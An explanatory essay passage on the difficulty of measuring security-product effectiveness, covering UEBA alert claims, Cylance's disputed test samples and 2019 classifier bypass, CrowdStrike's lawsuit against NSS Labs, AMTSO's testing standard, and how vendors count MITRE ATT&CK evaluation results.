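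Customers therefore tend to report what they can count. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen et al., 2026) collected such reports about risk-based alerting, which resembles UEBA but adds up risk scores without learning a baseline. One company reported 80% fewer alerts, and another an 800-fold reduction. Either result could be a great success, but software that misses attacks can also produce fewer alerts. One detector in *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* raised fewer than one false alarm every two days on the CERT data but found almost none of the attackers. The researchers could see this because CERT had planted the attacks. A real company, without a record of the attacks, might have judged the same detector good because it raised so few alarms.

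Attacks discovered in other ways, such as through a police tip-off, give some idea of what a detector misses, but they leave out the attacks nobody noticed. If no one discovers an insider, the record lists their activity as harmless, and researchers who later test a detector on that record will count an alert about the insider as a false positive. Even the Los Alamos data have this gap, since they identify the red team's logins but could also contain activity from a real intruder whom nobody noticed.

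A company can put known attacks into its own data by hiring a red team without telling its analysts, then count how many of those attacks the product flags. The count covers only the attacks the red team tried, and outsiders on a two-week contract will probably not behave like an employee who has known the systems for ten years. Still, this would make a vague claim about hidden threats testable, and a buyer could arrange it during the trial period that Gartner recommended.

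### The end of the stand-alone market

Sadowski and colleagues forecast that spending would reach $352 million by 2020, seven times the 2015 level, and predicted in the same guide that the stand-alone market would cease to exist by 2021. They also placed UEBA just past the peak of Gartner's hype cycle, heading into the trough. The spending forecast became hard to check as UEBA merged into other products, because customers who get it as part of a SIEM don't pay a separate price for it.

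The consolidation was well under way when the guide came out. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's Aruba had bought Niara, VMware had bought E8 Security, RSA had bought Fortscale, and One Identity had bought Balabit. Exabeam and Securonix had added enough functions to compete as SIEM vendors, and every SIEM vendor in the two categories Gartner considered most visionary already offered some behaviour analytics. The guide listed eight stand-alone vendors and 57 that had built UEBA into other products. Micro Focus bought Interset, one of the eight stand-alone vendors, in 2019, and Exabeam merged with LogRhythm in 2024.

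Splunk's product lasted longer than Gartner expected. Splunk entered the market by buying the start-up Caspida, and it sold the resulting product separately as Splunk UBA until December 2025. According to Splunk's *User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)*, support for Splunk UBA will end in January 2027, and customers can now get UEBA only with the Premier edition of Splunk's SIEM. On the same page, Splunk says that UEBA "uncovers hidden risks that traditional rule-based tools miss", but it does not say how many.

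Part of the category has also survived under another name. *Splunk User Behavior Analytics Alternatives*, a page on the customer-review site Gartner Peer Insights, lists the old product under "insider risk management", which Gartner defines partly by its "behavior-based risk models". Insider risk management is narrower than UEBA because it covers mainly trusted staff and suppliers, but that is where the 2018 guide had found the methods least proven. On the same site, Securonix has an average rating of 4.7 from 440 reviews. Customers can judge a product's ease of use and support, but their ratings can't account for attacks they never learned about.

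This history can be read more favourably, since a technology can disappear as a product because everyone has adopted it, much as spell-checking became part of word processors. TMCnet's *Gurucul is Named a Vendor to Watch for Insider Threat Defense* (2019), a press release from one of the eight vendors, quotes Gartner as taking this view. Gartner said that behaviour monitoring had been "so effective in helping other technologies be better" that the market for general-purpose UEBA was under threat.

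Recent research gives some support to the view that unusual behaviour is a poor reason to raise an alarm by itself but useful alongside other evidence. In Canale's simulation, well-tuned rules found 52% of attacks within the limit of ten false alarms a day, while combinations of those rules with behaviour baselines found 63% to 71%. Uetz and colleagues tested five ways of ranking alerts on eight datasets, using a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Ranking by rarity alone scored at most 0.48 on average, but a weighted combination of all five scored 0.92, compared with 0.72 for the severity level that the rule's author had assigned. Rarity did especially badly where the attack had caused most of the alerts, because that made the attack's alerts common.

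This support is limited because only one of the eight datasets came from a real company, and its attack was simulated. The datasets also contained only alerts, so an attack step that no rule had detected could not count as a miss. When Canale added attack types after tuning the rules, the share of attacks found by the best combination fell from 97% to 30%. That drop matters because UEBA's main attraction was that it would catch attacks nobody had thought of.

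The absorption of UEBA into the SIEM is also weak evidence about how well it detects attackers. UEBA was expensive, added another screen to watch, and often analysed logs that the SIEM already held, which are good reasons to merge the two whether or not UEBA catches many attackers. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) reports that rules and learned models still produce far more false positives than analysts can review. It proposes AI agents that would model each user's normal behaviour and explain why an event is suspicious. An agent that could read the accountant's emails might well discover the tax claim and save an analyst an hour. But if she was already stealing when the agent was installed, it would learn her thefts as part of her normal behaviour.

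## Next-generation endpoint protection: Cylance, CrowdStrike and the dispute over testing

A company that buys behaviour analytics seldom knows which attacks its logs contain, so it can't count the ones the product missed. Software that blocks malicious files should be easier to judge, because a tester can run each file on an unprotected computer to see whether it does harm, then put the same files on a protected computer and count how many get through. Commercial laboratories sell such tests. But in 2016 and 2017, when Cylance, CrowdStrike and other start-ups were trying to replace established antivirus products, sellers and testers argued over who should choose the files, which settings should be on, and whether a tester needed the seller's permission.

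The start-ups sold endpoint protection, software on laptops and servers that blocks or reports attacks. They called their products "next-generation" because the products relied more on machine learning than on lists of known malware.

### Lists of known malware and trained classifiers

The simplest antivirus program keeps a list of hashes of known malware. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and the program blocks any new file whose hash is on the list. This method almost never blocks a harmless file by mistake, but an attacker can defeat it by changing a single byte of the malware, which produces a completely different hash. A signature describes a sequence of bytes typical of one family of malware, so it can match an altered file as long as that sequence is intact. Both methods require somebody to find and analyse the malware first.

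A good classifier can block files that nobody has analysed, because new malware often resembles old malware. Its developer collects many files known to be malicious or harmless and records features of each, such as its size, how its contents are arranged and which operating system functions it uses. Training adjusts a mathematical model, in Cylance's case a neural network, until most of the malicious files get high scores and most of the harmless ones get low scores. The product then scores every new file and blocks those above a threshold. Cylance described the score as the statistical probability that a file is malicious.

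A lower threshold stops more malware but also more legitimate software. No threshold helps against an attacker who logs in with a stolen password and uses only the tools already on the machine.

The old and new products differed less than this description suggests. Sophos, an established antivirus company, said that its industry had long ago stopped relying mainly on hashes, and several older vendors also used machine learning.

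### What Cylance claimed

Stuart McClure, a former chief technology officer of the antivirus company McAfee, founded Cylance in 2012 with Ryan Permeh. Cylance told a US Senate committee that its purpose was to use artificial intelligence to stop attacks before they occur. When it launched its main product, CylancePROTECT, Cylance (2014) said that the software worked without signatures and made "unknown future attacks useless". It also called the product "Future-Proof Endpoint Security" in a data sheet. After a series of public demonstrations, Cylance (2015) announced that the product blocked 99% of threats while older products missed half or more, and described it as the "first and only true" next-generation antivirus.

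Only some of these claims can be tested. Nobody can refute "only true", because Cylance could always define "true" to exclude a competitor. The 99% figure can be tested if someone other than Cylance picks the threats. A tester can check the promise about future attacks by freezing the product and waiting for new attacks to try against it.

For its *Predictive Malware Response Test* (2018), the British laboratory SE Labs took a Cylance model from May 2015, cut it off from the internet so that it could not receive updates, and exposed it to major threats that appeared later. The results favoured Cylance. This was a fairly severe test in Mayo's sense, because a product that only recognised known malware would very probably have failed it. However, Cylance had hired the laboratory, and threats that became notorious are not a random sample of all the malware that appeared after May 2015. The test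 supports the claim that the model could recognise some malware written after it was built, which is impressive, but it can't support the claims "99%" or "future-proof".

### Forty-eight files and a misnamed percentage

Cylance encouraged prospective customers to test products themselves and gave them malware to use. In the autumn of 2016, a software engineer ran 48 files from Cylance against its product and several competitors. Only Cylance's product flagged all 48. The engineer examined the files and became suspicious of nine. In April 2017, the technology site Ars Technica reported that tests by the customer, Ars Technica staff and independent researchers had found malware in only two of the nine, and that the other seven were harmless. SecurityWeek's *Cylance Battles Malware Testing Industry* recounts that the engineer came to believe Cylance had tried to close the sale by supplying files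 its competitors would not detect.

The same article calculated that seven wrong detections out of 48 gave Cylance a false positive rate of "just over 14.5%". The division is right but the name is wrong, as the full results show:

| | 41 malicious files | 7 harmless files |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by Cylance | 41 | 7 |
| Not flagged | 0 | 0 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless files that a product flags. Cylance flagged all seven in this test, so its rate was 7/7, or 100%. The fraction 7/48 is the share of its alerts that were wrong, so its precision was 41/48, or about 85%.

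Neither percentage shows how the product would behave in an office. If it really blocked 14.5% of harmless files, customers would not keep it. The 100% is also uninformative, because the seven files were altered copies of malware, not ordinary software. Measuring the false positive rate requires a large collection of normal programs. AV-TEST, a test laboratory, had tested Cylance on such programs in December 2015 and, according to Sophos, counted 26 false positives, compared with an average of three for all the products in the test. That was a poor result, although Sophos was a competitor and did not state how many harmless programs AV-TEST had used.

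The harmless files did more to distort the comparison with competitors. A perfect product would have flagged only the 41 malicious files and not the seven harmless ones. In a demonstration that treated all 48 as malware, it would have scored 85%, below Cylance's 100%.

Cylance denied cheating. It said the broken files began as malware downloaded from a site that collects samples, where it chose files that at least ten antivirus products already flagged. It then ran them through packers, programs that compress or scramble a file so that its hash changes, to imitate attackers who disguise old malware as new. Packing a file that was already packed sometimes broke it. The company had made the samples for its own use, but after a couple of months staff began sharing them with partners and prospective customers. It said it had corrected the process months earlier and now checked that each altered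 file still worked. SC Media's *Cylance denies providing fake malware samples* quotes Chad Skipper, the vice president in charge of product testing, as saying that the original files were certainly malware and that a broken one "still has the earmarks" of it.

This is a reasonable defence of the product, since attackers also produce broken malware and a customer loses nothing if the software blocks a copy that doesn't work. The seven alerts resemble the benign triggers that SOC analysts complain about, where a detector correctly recognises something that happens to do no harm. But the argument fails as a defence of the test, because the demonstration recorded a miss when a competitor's product correctly ignored a harmless file. The process also had a built-in bias that required no dishonesty. Staff who saw Cylance's product miss a sample had a reason to check whether the sample worked, but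 nothing prompted them to check the samples that only Cylance's product detected.

Carbon Black and Panda, two of the companies that condemned Cylance most strongly, sold competing products. Of the people SecurityWeek interviewed, only Vikram Phatak, chief executive of the laboratory NSS Labs, thought the problem was the execution and not the approach. He wasn't disinterested either, since Skipper had just praised NSS for helping to make tests more realistic, and Cylance had scored 99.69% in an NSS test two months before. Roberts (2017), in *Cyber Firms Behaving Badly*, summarised the affair in Fortune as Cylance "stuffing what look to be false positives into its testing demos". No outsider could establish whether Cylance had done so on purpose, but a buyer didn't need to know, because the comparison was invalid either way.

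### Cylance's case against the laboratories

Cylance handed out samples partly because it distrusted the laboratories that normally supply them. Its paper *The Hidden Cost of Pay to Play AV Testing* (2016) accused some laboratories of colluding with older vendors. It said that most of these let vendors choose which samples to include, and that some sold vendors "editorial rights" over a report before publication. It also pointed out that nobody pays for a test showing how badly their own product performs. Cylance's immediate complaint was about tests that its competitor Symantec had commissioned from two laboratories, AV-Comparatives and MRG Effitas. According to Cylance, AV-Comparatives had used a pirated copy of Cylance's product that was almost a year old, badly configured and without access to the online console.

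In the same post, Cylance said that this crippled copy had still stopped all of the 500 most common malicious samples and 98% of 50 malicious websites. Cylance could not consistently dismiss the test as flawed and also cite its favourable results as evidence for the product.

In its best-known argument, Cylance contrasted a senior Symantec executive's 2014 statement that traditional antivirus caught only 45% of cyberattacks with the 100% scores that laboratories regularly gave Symantec's products. "So, which is it?" Cylance asked. Both figures could be true, because the 45% is a share of attacks, many of which use stolen passwords or legitimate tools, and the 100% is a share of the malware samples in a test. A buyer can therefore learn little about attacks in general from a high score on samples, including Cylance's own 99%.

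Skipper added that other vendors drew on a shared list of threats kept by the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO). A product is almost certain to recognise malware whose hash its maker already has. SecurityWeek put this to David Harley, an independent researcher, who replied that testers used such lists mainly to certify that a product met a minimum standard. A comparative test has to include malware that some vendors don't know, or it would show little difference between products. An anonymous tester said he collected samples by watching new attacks himself, and believed most laboratories did the same. He accepted that Cylance was at a disadvantage in some tests but thought the disadvantage was "one of its own making", because its approach did not cover every threat.

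Cylance instead advised customers to test products themselves by gathering samples from several sources, checking that each one worked, and forming their own opinion. The advice is sound, and the affair of the 48 files came to light only because one customer followed it. But few customers have that engineer's skills, and a small test can't support sellers' claims. Under a standard approximation called the rule of three, if a product misses nothing in *n* random trials, we can be 95% confident only that its true miss rate is below about 3/*n*. With the 41 working samples, that limit is 3/41, or about 7%. To support "stops 99%", the customer would need about 300 randomly chosen samples with no misses. John Shaw of Sophos told SecurityWeek that a statistically significant, realistic test was "close to impossible" for one customer. He had an interest in saying so, but the arithmetic supports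 his claim. Viscuso of Carbon Black added that customers should try complete attacks as well as files, since attackers also use documents and the computer's own tools.

### The fight with Sophos

Sophos and Cylance had been accusing each other of rigged tests since the previous year. In the summer of 2016, Sophos said that Cylance had been switching off competitors' protection in "Unbelievable", its touring demonstration show. At an event in Las Vegas, a Sophos customer asked to see the settings and found that important default features of the Sophos product were off. Sophos said that its product won when Cylance restored them and repeated the test.

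Sophos then obtained a copy of CylancePROTECT through a reseller and published a video of its own comparison, which it said used default and recommended settings. Cylance contacted the reseller about breaches of the licence and, according to Sophos, threatened "retribution" unless the video came down. Sophos withdrew it at the reseller's request. Sophos also claimed that Cylance was using Sophos's products in public demonstrations, in breach of their licences, while refusing to license its own product to Sophos.

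Cylance told nearly the same story with the roles reversed. In a sarcastic list of instructions for producing a misleading comparison, Cylance (2016) accused an unnamed older vendor of having a partner make a "purposely misleading" video. One step was to disable CylancePROTECT's memory protection and script control. In *Sophos Yet So Far*, Permeh (2016) replied to Sophos in four sentences, including "We don't game tests and never will." Skipper followed with a test in which Cylance had stopped all but 12 of 3,700 samples. iTnews' *Sophos and Cylance in public fight over cheating* noted that Cylance had not published the full criteria. A few months earlier, Cylance's *AI vs AV Gorillas and Germans and Gartner Oh My* (2016) had faulted Symantec for claiming superior protection based on internal tests with "zero details".

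Both companies had money at stake. Cylance had just raised $100 million and was growing fast, mainly by taking business from companies like Sophos, which had more than 200,000 customers. CRN's *Sophos Slams Cylance In Blog Post* reported that Symantec had also published a critical comparison the previous December. Without the video and both sets of settings, nobody outside the two companies could tell which of them had crippled the other's product, or whether both had.

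The published scores are more informative when they stand next to each other, with the party that arranged or announced each test:

| Test | Arranged or announced by | Cylance | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, 2015 | Cylance | 99% | Older products missed half or more |
| AV-TEST, December 2015 | AV-TEST, cited by Sophos | 5.5 of 6 points for protection | Sophos: 6 of 6 |
| MRG Effitas, June 2016 | Sophos | 91% | Sophos: 97% |
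| Test session, 2016 | Cylance | 99.7% | None reported |
| AV-TEST, February 2017 | Cylance | Over 97% | Average of five competitors: 42% |
| NSS Labs, February 2017 | NSS Labs | 99.69% | SentinelOne: 99.79% |

Cylance's percentages stay between 91% and 99.7%, whoever arranged the test, which suggests that the product was good at stopping malicious files, even if 99% was among its better results. The comparisons with competitors vary far more, from 6 points behind Sophos to 55 points ahead of a group of five that included Sophos. Barker (2017), in *Cylance outshines competition in AV testing stakes*, reported the 42% average without explaining why such widely used products did so badly. Cylance said in its press release that the study showed how much the other products depended on regular updates, online lookups and monitoring how programs behave. At least part of the study therefore seems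 to have withheld these aids, which an office computer would normally have. Such a test is useful for a machine that is rarely online, but it doesn't support a general claim that the competitors miss more than half of all malware.

### The flaw of 2019

All these tests used malware whose makers had probably paid little attention to Cylance. In July 2019, researchers at the company Skylight Cyber studied the product as an attacker might and found that simple changes to malicious files, which left the malware working, would usually make Cylance's classifier score them as harmless. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, put the reported success rate at about 85% of the malicious files tested. Cylance's internal tests gave 50%. The center considered the difference unimportant because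 an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

These figures are consistent with the earlier scores, because a product can stop 99% of the malware in circulation and only 15% or 50% of the malware that somebody has altered to get past it. But they contradict the "future-proof" claim and show a weakness in Cylance's argument against signatures, which was that attackers alter their files to avoid detection. Attackers who altered malware to evade hash lists in 2016 could be expected to do the same to evade classifiers once enough companies used them.

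Cylance released a patch within three days and sent it to customers automatically. The patch removed the classifier features that were easiest to manipulate and added checks for tampering, and Cylance called the flaw "fully remediated". The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the specific technique and make similar ones harder to find. But based on experience with other neural networks, it judged that the remaining features "almost certainly" left attackers enough room to fool the classifier. It said it knew of no public evidence on whether this held for the structure of files. It advised makers of security products to keep signatures and rules alongside machine learning, much as Cylance's older competitors had argued.

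Cylance then asked SE Labs for a retest. According to BlackBerry Cylance, SE Labs altered common malware using the researchers' technique and several others, and the new version detected every variation. The company's summary does not give the number of files. The company also disputed that the original technique had been a "universal bypass", saying it affected only one of the product's protective components. The retest is good evidence that the patch worked against the methods SE Labs tried, but it can't resolve the center's doubt about methods that nobody had tried yet. This cycle of attack and repair is close to what Böhme recommends.

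By then Cylance belonged to BlackBerry, the former phone maker, which had bought it in February 2019. BlackBerry sold the business to Arctic Wolf, another security company, in 2025.

### CrowdStrike's attempt to stop a test

CrowdStrike, which later advertised its scores in MITRE's public tests, sold an endpoint product called Falcon that combined machine learning with EDR. In August 2016, it announced that its machine learning had "earned a 100% efficacy rating" in a test by SE Labs (CrowdStrike, 2016). Six months later, it went to court to stop NSS Labs from publishing a worse result.

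NSS, based in Texas, sold reports on public tests comparing competing products. It also sold private tests to vendors, with confidential results. In April 2016 CrowdStrike hired NSS for a private test of Falcon and was unhappy with the work. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) reports one complaint, that the tests had treated legitimate programs such as Skype as malicious. NSS did more testing and then told CrowdStrike that it would also include Falcon in a public test. CrowdStrike declined to take part. Phatak held that any product fit for public sale was fit for public testing. When CrowdStrike blocked NSS from buying Falcon, NSS obtained it through another company, Constellation. CrowdStrike found out and disconnected that copy from its online service before the test was complete.

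CrowdStrike sued NSS on February 10, 2017, four days before NSS was due to present its results at the RSA Conference, one of the industry's main events. CrowdStrike argued that NSS had broken the agreement on private testing, taken trade secrets and induced Constellation to break its contract. CrowdStrike's standard terms barred customers from giving third parties access to its products and prohibited "any competitive analysis". Some AI models have similar conditions of use. Under such terms, a customer who doubts a product may not be free to ask an outsider to check it.

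In *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.*, the US District Court for the District of Delaware refused to block publication of NSS's report. On the private agreement, the judge was not convinced that NSS had used confidential information from the private test in the public one. If NSS had wrongly kept a copy of the software, CrowdStrike could claim damages for that later. On trade secrets, NSS had only measured how Falcon responded to attacks, and its report did not reveal how the software worked internally. The judge found no evidence that NSS had known the terms of Constellation's contract, and if anyone had broken that contract, it was Constellation.

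The judge also reasoned that CrowdStrike could publicly correct any errors, so the harm to its reputation would not be irreparable, whereas NSS could hardly stay in business if every vendor who disliked its methods could stop a report. The public had "a very real interest" in information about products, the judge said, citing the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, which voids clauses in standard-form contracts that forbid customers to assess a product's performance. The judge cited the law only as a sign of where the public interest lay and did not rule that CrowdStrike's ban on competitive analysis was void. The case never reached a trial that could have settled that question.

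NSS published its results and rated Falcon "Caution", the lowest rating on a scale that ran from "Recommended" through "Neutral". SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Vs NSS Labs, Round 2* reports that Falcon scored 74.17%, while three other next-generation vendors, Cylance, SentinelOne and Invincea, all scored above 99%. CrowdStrike called the test incomplete and flawed, and called NSS a "pay-for-play" business. NSS replied that it had not given Falcon zeros for the parts of the test that NSS could not finish. It also said that Falcon had missed several attacks before the disconnection, and that a complete test would not have changed those misses.

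CrowdStrike told customers to rely instead on SE Labs and AV-Comparatives. Three months earlier, Cylance had accused AV-Comparatives of serving Symantec. The two labs' results did not always favor CrowdStrike. In AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test March 2017* (2017), its product raised 125 false alarms. AV-Comparatives warned against reading too much into the figure, because the product was new to its tests and several of the wrongly flagged files came from games, which companies tend to forbid on their networks.

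### The retraction

In May 2019 the two companies settled on confidential terms, and NSS withdrew its result. SearchSecurity's *CrowdStrike, NSS Labs settle legal disputes over product testing* quotes NSS's statement that the testing was incomplete and that Falcon "was not properly configured with prevention capabilities enabled". NSS also apologised and said the results were inaccurate and did not meet its standards for publication.

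NSS made the statement as part of a settlement, so it may have conceded more than it believed in order to end an expensive case. But the point about configuration is specific, and it undermines NSS's main reply from 2017. If the features that block attacks were off, that may be why Falcon missed attacks before the disconnection. The 74.17% score should therefore carry no weight. NSS never published a corrected score, so the retraction isn't evidence that Falcon would have matched the others' 99%.

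Responsibility for the error is harder to assign. SIEM vendors routinely blame bad results on the customer's configuration, usually without proof, but here the tester eventually admitted that the configuration was at fault. CrowdStrike's engineers could probably have prevented the mistake by helping to set up the product, but they would not help. But NSS knew that CrowdStrike was not cooperating and that part of the test was missing, and it could have reported this without giving a percentage and a rating.

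The episode also tests the judge's assumption that CrowdStrike could repair the damage by arguing in public. CrowdStrike did argue, within days, but readers could not check who was right until NSS conceded 27 months later. The judge had noted that people lose interest in old products because the technology changes so fast, and had counted this as a reason not to delay NSS's report. It is equally a reason not to delay a correction. A laboratory could avoid this problem by publishing its settings with the score, so that the vendor or an expert customer could find a mistake within a week.

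### AMTSO and the right to see the test plan

While that case was still open, NSS brought its own antitrust suit on September 18, 2018, against CrowdStrike, Symantec, the antivirus company ESET and AMTSO. AMTSO was founded in 2008 to improve the testing of anti-malware products, and its members include both vendors and testers. In May 2018 the members had voted for a testing standard that requires testers to disclose a test plan to vendors in advance but does not prescribe a particular method.

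NSS argued that vendors who know a test's plan can prepare their products for it, so customers see results they won't get against real attackers. It alleged that the vendors had agreed to boycott laboratories that ignored the standard and to forbid comparative testing in their licences. A Symantec employee had written to AMTSO's members that his company would not deal with testers who did not follow the standard. AMTSO argued in the standard that tests are more likely to be fair if testers and vendors communicate about the product and the method.

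Both AMTSO and NSS had a case, and the Falcon test supports AMTSO's, because a vendor who sees the planned settings in advance can point out that prevention is off. NSS's worry applies mainly to the attacks and samples, which a vendor doesn't need to see to check the configuration. A tester could disclose the settings and scoring rules beforehand, keep the samples secret until the test is over, and then release them so that others can look for broken files.

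The suit did not establish whether there had been a boycott. AMTSO asked for protection under a law that shields standards bodies from the strictest antitrust rules. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019) urged the court not to presume that AMTSO qualified. The law requires a balance of interests, and AMTSO conceded that vendors outnumbered testers among its members, by about three to one according to the National Law Review. The department observed that when one group holds most of the votes, even a 70% majority may not mean that the groups agree.

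In August 2019, in *NSS Labs, Inc. v. Symantec Corporation*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claims on other grounds. The standard was voluntary, and NSS was still testing without following it. ESET had voted against the standard, which made its alleged part in a conspiracy less plausible. NSS had also failed to explain which markets were harmed or how much power the vendors had in them. The judge allowed NSS to amend its complaint, but NSS dropped the case on December 3. By then, NSS Labs (2019) said, AMTSO had become "more fair and balanced" and vendors were working better with testers.

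Less than a year later, NSS closed. SecurityWeek's *Security Testing Company NSS Labs Ceases Operations* (2020) gave the date as October 15, 2020, and the reason as the effects of Covid. A former employee told SearchSecurity that the company had been running out of cash. NSS had not charged vendors to take part in its public tests, so its income had to come from selling reports to readers and private tests to the companies it rated.

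## MITRE's public tests and the claim of 100% detection

NSS Labs tested CrowdStrike's product against the company's will, gave it a rating and ended up in court. Since 2018, MITRE, which maintains the ATT&CK catalogue, has instead tested EDR products whose vendors volunteer. It publishes detailed results without scores or ratings, so vendors can choose how to count them, and several have claimed 100% detection.

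### How a round works

In *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, Trifiletti describes how MITRE's staff prepare each round. They choose a real group of attackers, study public reports of its methods, and build similar tools and a network to attack. Vendors install their products on the network, and the staff then carry out an intrusion as the group would, from the first break-in to the theft of data. In the detection tests, the products may only monitor the attack, so it always runs to its end. Separate protection tests allow them to block it.

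MITRE divides the attack into steps and each step into substeps, which are single actions such as running a particular program. It grades every substep by what the product showed. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, explain the grades. Suppose the attacker runs a program that copies passwords from a computer's memory:

| Grade | What the product shows |
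|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Telemetry | A record that the program ran, with no sign that it was malicious |
| General | An alert that the program was malicious |
| Tactic | An alert that also gives the attacker's aim, stealing passwords |
| Technique | An alert that also gives the method, copying them from memory |

The difference between telemetry and the higher grades matters most. An analyst who already suspects an attack can look up a telemetry record, but without an alert has no reason to look. MITRE also marks detections that came late and those that appeared only after the vendor changed its settings during the test.

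MITRE publishes the grades and leaves readers to judge the products. MITRE Engenuity, the offshoot that ran the early rounds, wrote that it did not rank products and that there was no "winner".

### Three percentages from one test

In 2021, CrowdStrike announced that its Falcon product had achieved "100% detection coverage" in a round that imitated the criminal groups Carbanak and FIN7. Falcon had raised an alert in each of the 20 steps. Shen and colleagues looked at the 174 substeps instead. Falcon had missed 22 of them entirely, and of the 152 it recorded, 88 raised no alarm. That leaves 64 with an alarm, so the same test gives three results:

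| Calculation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 steps | 100% | Share of the attack's stages with at least one alert |
| 152 of 174 substeps | 87% | Share of the attacker's actions that Falcon recorded |
| 64 of 174 substeps | 37% | Share of the attacker's actions that Falcon flagged as malicious |

All three percentages are correct. A security team checking whether it would have been warned at every stage of this intrusion should use the first. An investigator reconstructing what the attackers did needs the second. The third is the best guide to how often Falcon flagged individual actions, which matters if a real intruder uses only a few of those actions.

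The 100% figure was the easiest to reach because a product needed an alert on only one substep in each step, and steps had almost nine substeps on average. Twenty well-placed alerts, covering about 11% of the substeps, would have been enough to claim 100% detection.

Falcon's results were also mixed compared with other vendors'. It recorded more substeps than the average product in that round, which recorded 81% of them. But it raised an alarm on only 42% of the substeps it recorded (64 of 152), compared with an average of 70%. Shen and colleagues give Falcon's share as 46.2%, which does not match their own counts, but either figure is well below average.

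Shen and colleagues conclude that CrowdStrike's claim does not align with the results. That is a little harsh, because CrowdStrike stated in its headline that it was counting steps and mentioned the 174 substeps in its text. However, it did not say how many of those substeps Falcon missed.

### CrowdStrike's case for counting steps

CrowdStrike argued that a SOC needs to learn quickly that an attack is under way, but doesn't need an alert for every action the attacker takes, because each additional alert takes time to read. Falcon combined related signals into incidents, which CrowdStrike said had cut the number of alerts by 90%. The company said Falcon would have stopped the attack early if the rules had allowed it to block anything. It also quoted MITRE's description of the test as showing what products can do "under perfect circumstances", without the noise of an ordinary network.

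Much of this is persuasive. The analysts whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed would have welcomed fewer alerts, and Shen and colleagues give another reason not to count all substeps equally. They drew the 2022 round's attacks as graphs that connect each action to the ones it made possible. In one attack, a product that missed the loading of one malicious file would have lost the connection between the earlier and later actions, but a product that missed the loading of another file would have kept it. Most products did well by this measure, since 25 of the 30 recorded enough to connect the attack's steps.

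But the test could not show that Falcon had correctly withheld alerts on 88 substeps. MITRE did not measure false alarms until 2024. When every graded action is part of an attack, every alert is correct, and a product that flags everything gets the best possible score. A product that recognises an action but correctly withholds an alert gets the same grade as one that fails to identify the action as malicious. To tell them apart, a tester has to include harmless activity and count the alerts it causes. Shen and colleagues asked MITRE to publish the volume of false alarms for this reason.

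Other ways of counting can give rates above 100%. In the Carbanak and FIN7 round, MITRE counted every detection, even when a single substep had several. Shen and colleagues list 7,350 detections for 29 products, so the average product's detections came to about 146% of the number of substeps. From 2022, MITRE counted only the most detailed detection for each substep.

Vendors still made competing claims in 2023. According to Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025), Palo Alto Networks was the only vendor to claim a "perfect score" that year, yet CrowdStrike and Microsoft also reported 100%. CrowdStrike and Microsoft had counted differently, since their products had recorded some of the attacker's actions without raising an alert. CrowdStrike again gave its figure "across all 19 steps". Cynet, a competitor, complained about a claim of 100% detection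 that left out a third of the substeps.

### Preparing for a known attacker

IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR*, a guide in the German trade press, calls the evaluations an open-book test. MITRE names the attackers months in advance, their techniques are in the public catalogue, and vendors configure their products to match and may adjust them during the test. Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* describes an optional fourth day on which vendors could repeat steps to try for a better result.

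Because MITRE marks the detections that followed such changes, a careful reader can leave them out. IT-Administrator explains why that may be wise. A detection after a change shows that the vendor can set up the product to find an attack it already knows about. A customer without experts to make similar adjustments will get the performance of the original settings. (AI benchmark scores likewise vary with the harness, the software around the model.)

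Changes that a vendor makes before the test are harder to see. In *Decoding the 2025 MITRE ATT&CK® Evals*, Chelmo (2026) describes a "MITRE Mode", a version of the product tuned for the test that customers would not normally run. He also says that many vendors in the 2023 round had added a leaked copy of MITRE's testing tool to their data on known threats. If so, their products may have recognised the tool rather than the attackers' behaviour, much as antivirus software recognises a file on a list. Chelmo directs product marketing at Exabeam, which works with these vendors' products, and he offers no evidence for the allegation.

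He suggests testing an ordinary copy bought from a reseller. That would stop a vendor from supplying a special version, but a tester who sets up a product without the vendor's help can make mistakes, as NSS Labs' withdrawn result for Falcon shows.

Tuning became most obvious in 2024, when MITRE added harmless activity and began counting alerts. Techzine reports that some vendors responded by turning all kinds of noise into alerts, which would overwhelm a real SOC. IT-Administrator cites the research firm Forrester's calculation that one product raised more than a million alerts in three scenarios. In CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors*, William Booth, who ran the evaluations, said some vendors had higher false positive rates than detection rates.

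A test that vendors can prepare for is not severe in Mayo's sense, because a product tuned for it may pass without being able to detect any other attacker. But Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, says that vendors use the preparation to improve their products. Customers benefit if the vendor then ships those improvements with settings they can tolerate.

Apparent progress between rounds is not good evidence that products improved either. Products raised alarms on 70% of the substeps they recorded in the Carbanak and FIN7 round and on 86% in 2022, but MITRE had changed the attacks. Every product recorded the technique of archiving collected data in the earlier round, but only one of 30 did in 2022. Shen and colleagues infer that attackers can carry out one technique in such different ways that detecting it once is little evidence that a product will detect it again. The same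 problem affects the counts of ATT&CK techniques that sellers use to measure a SIEM's coverage.

Results from companies' own networks are much worse. Picus Security's *Picus Research Finds Defenses Block Only 37% of Post-Compromise Attacker Actions* (2026) covers more than 338 million simulated attacks in working networks during the first half of 2026. The organisations logged 58% of the attacks, but only 14% raised an alert. Picus sells such simulations, so it gains from finding weaknesses. Its figures also cover many products and configurations, so they can't be compared directly with Falcon's 87% and 37%. But they show that products in working networks also often record an attack without raising an alert.

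### From 30 vendors to 11

MITRE's tests attracted more vendors in each of the first four rounds, but participation has since collapsed:

| Round | Attackers imitated | Vendors |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | APT3 | 12 |
| 2019 | APT29 | 21 |
| 2020 | Carbanak and FIN7 | 29 |
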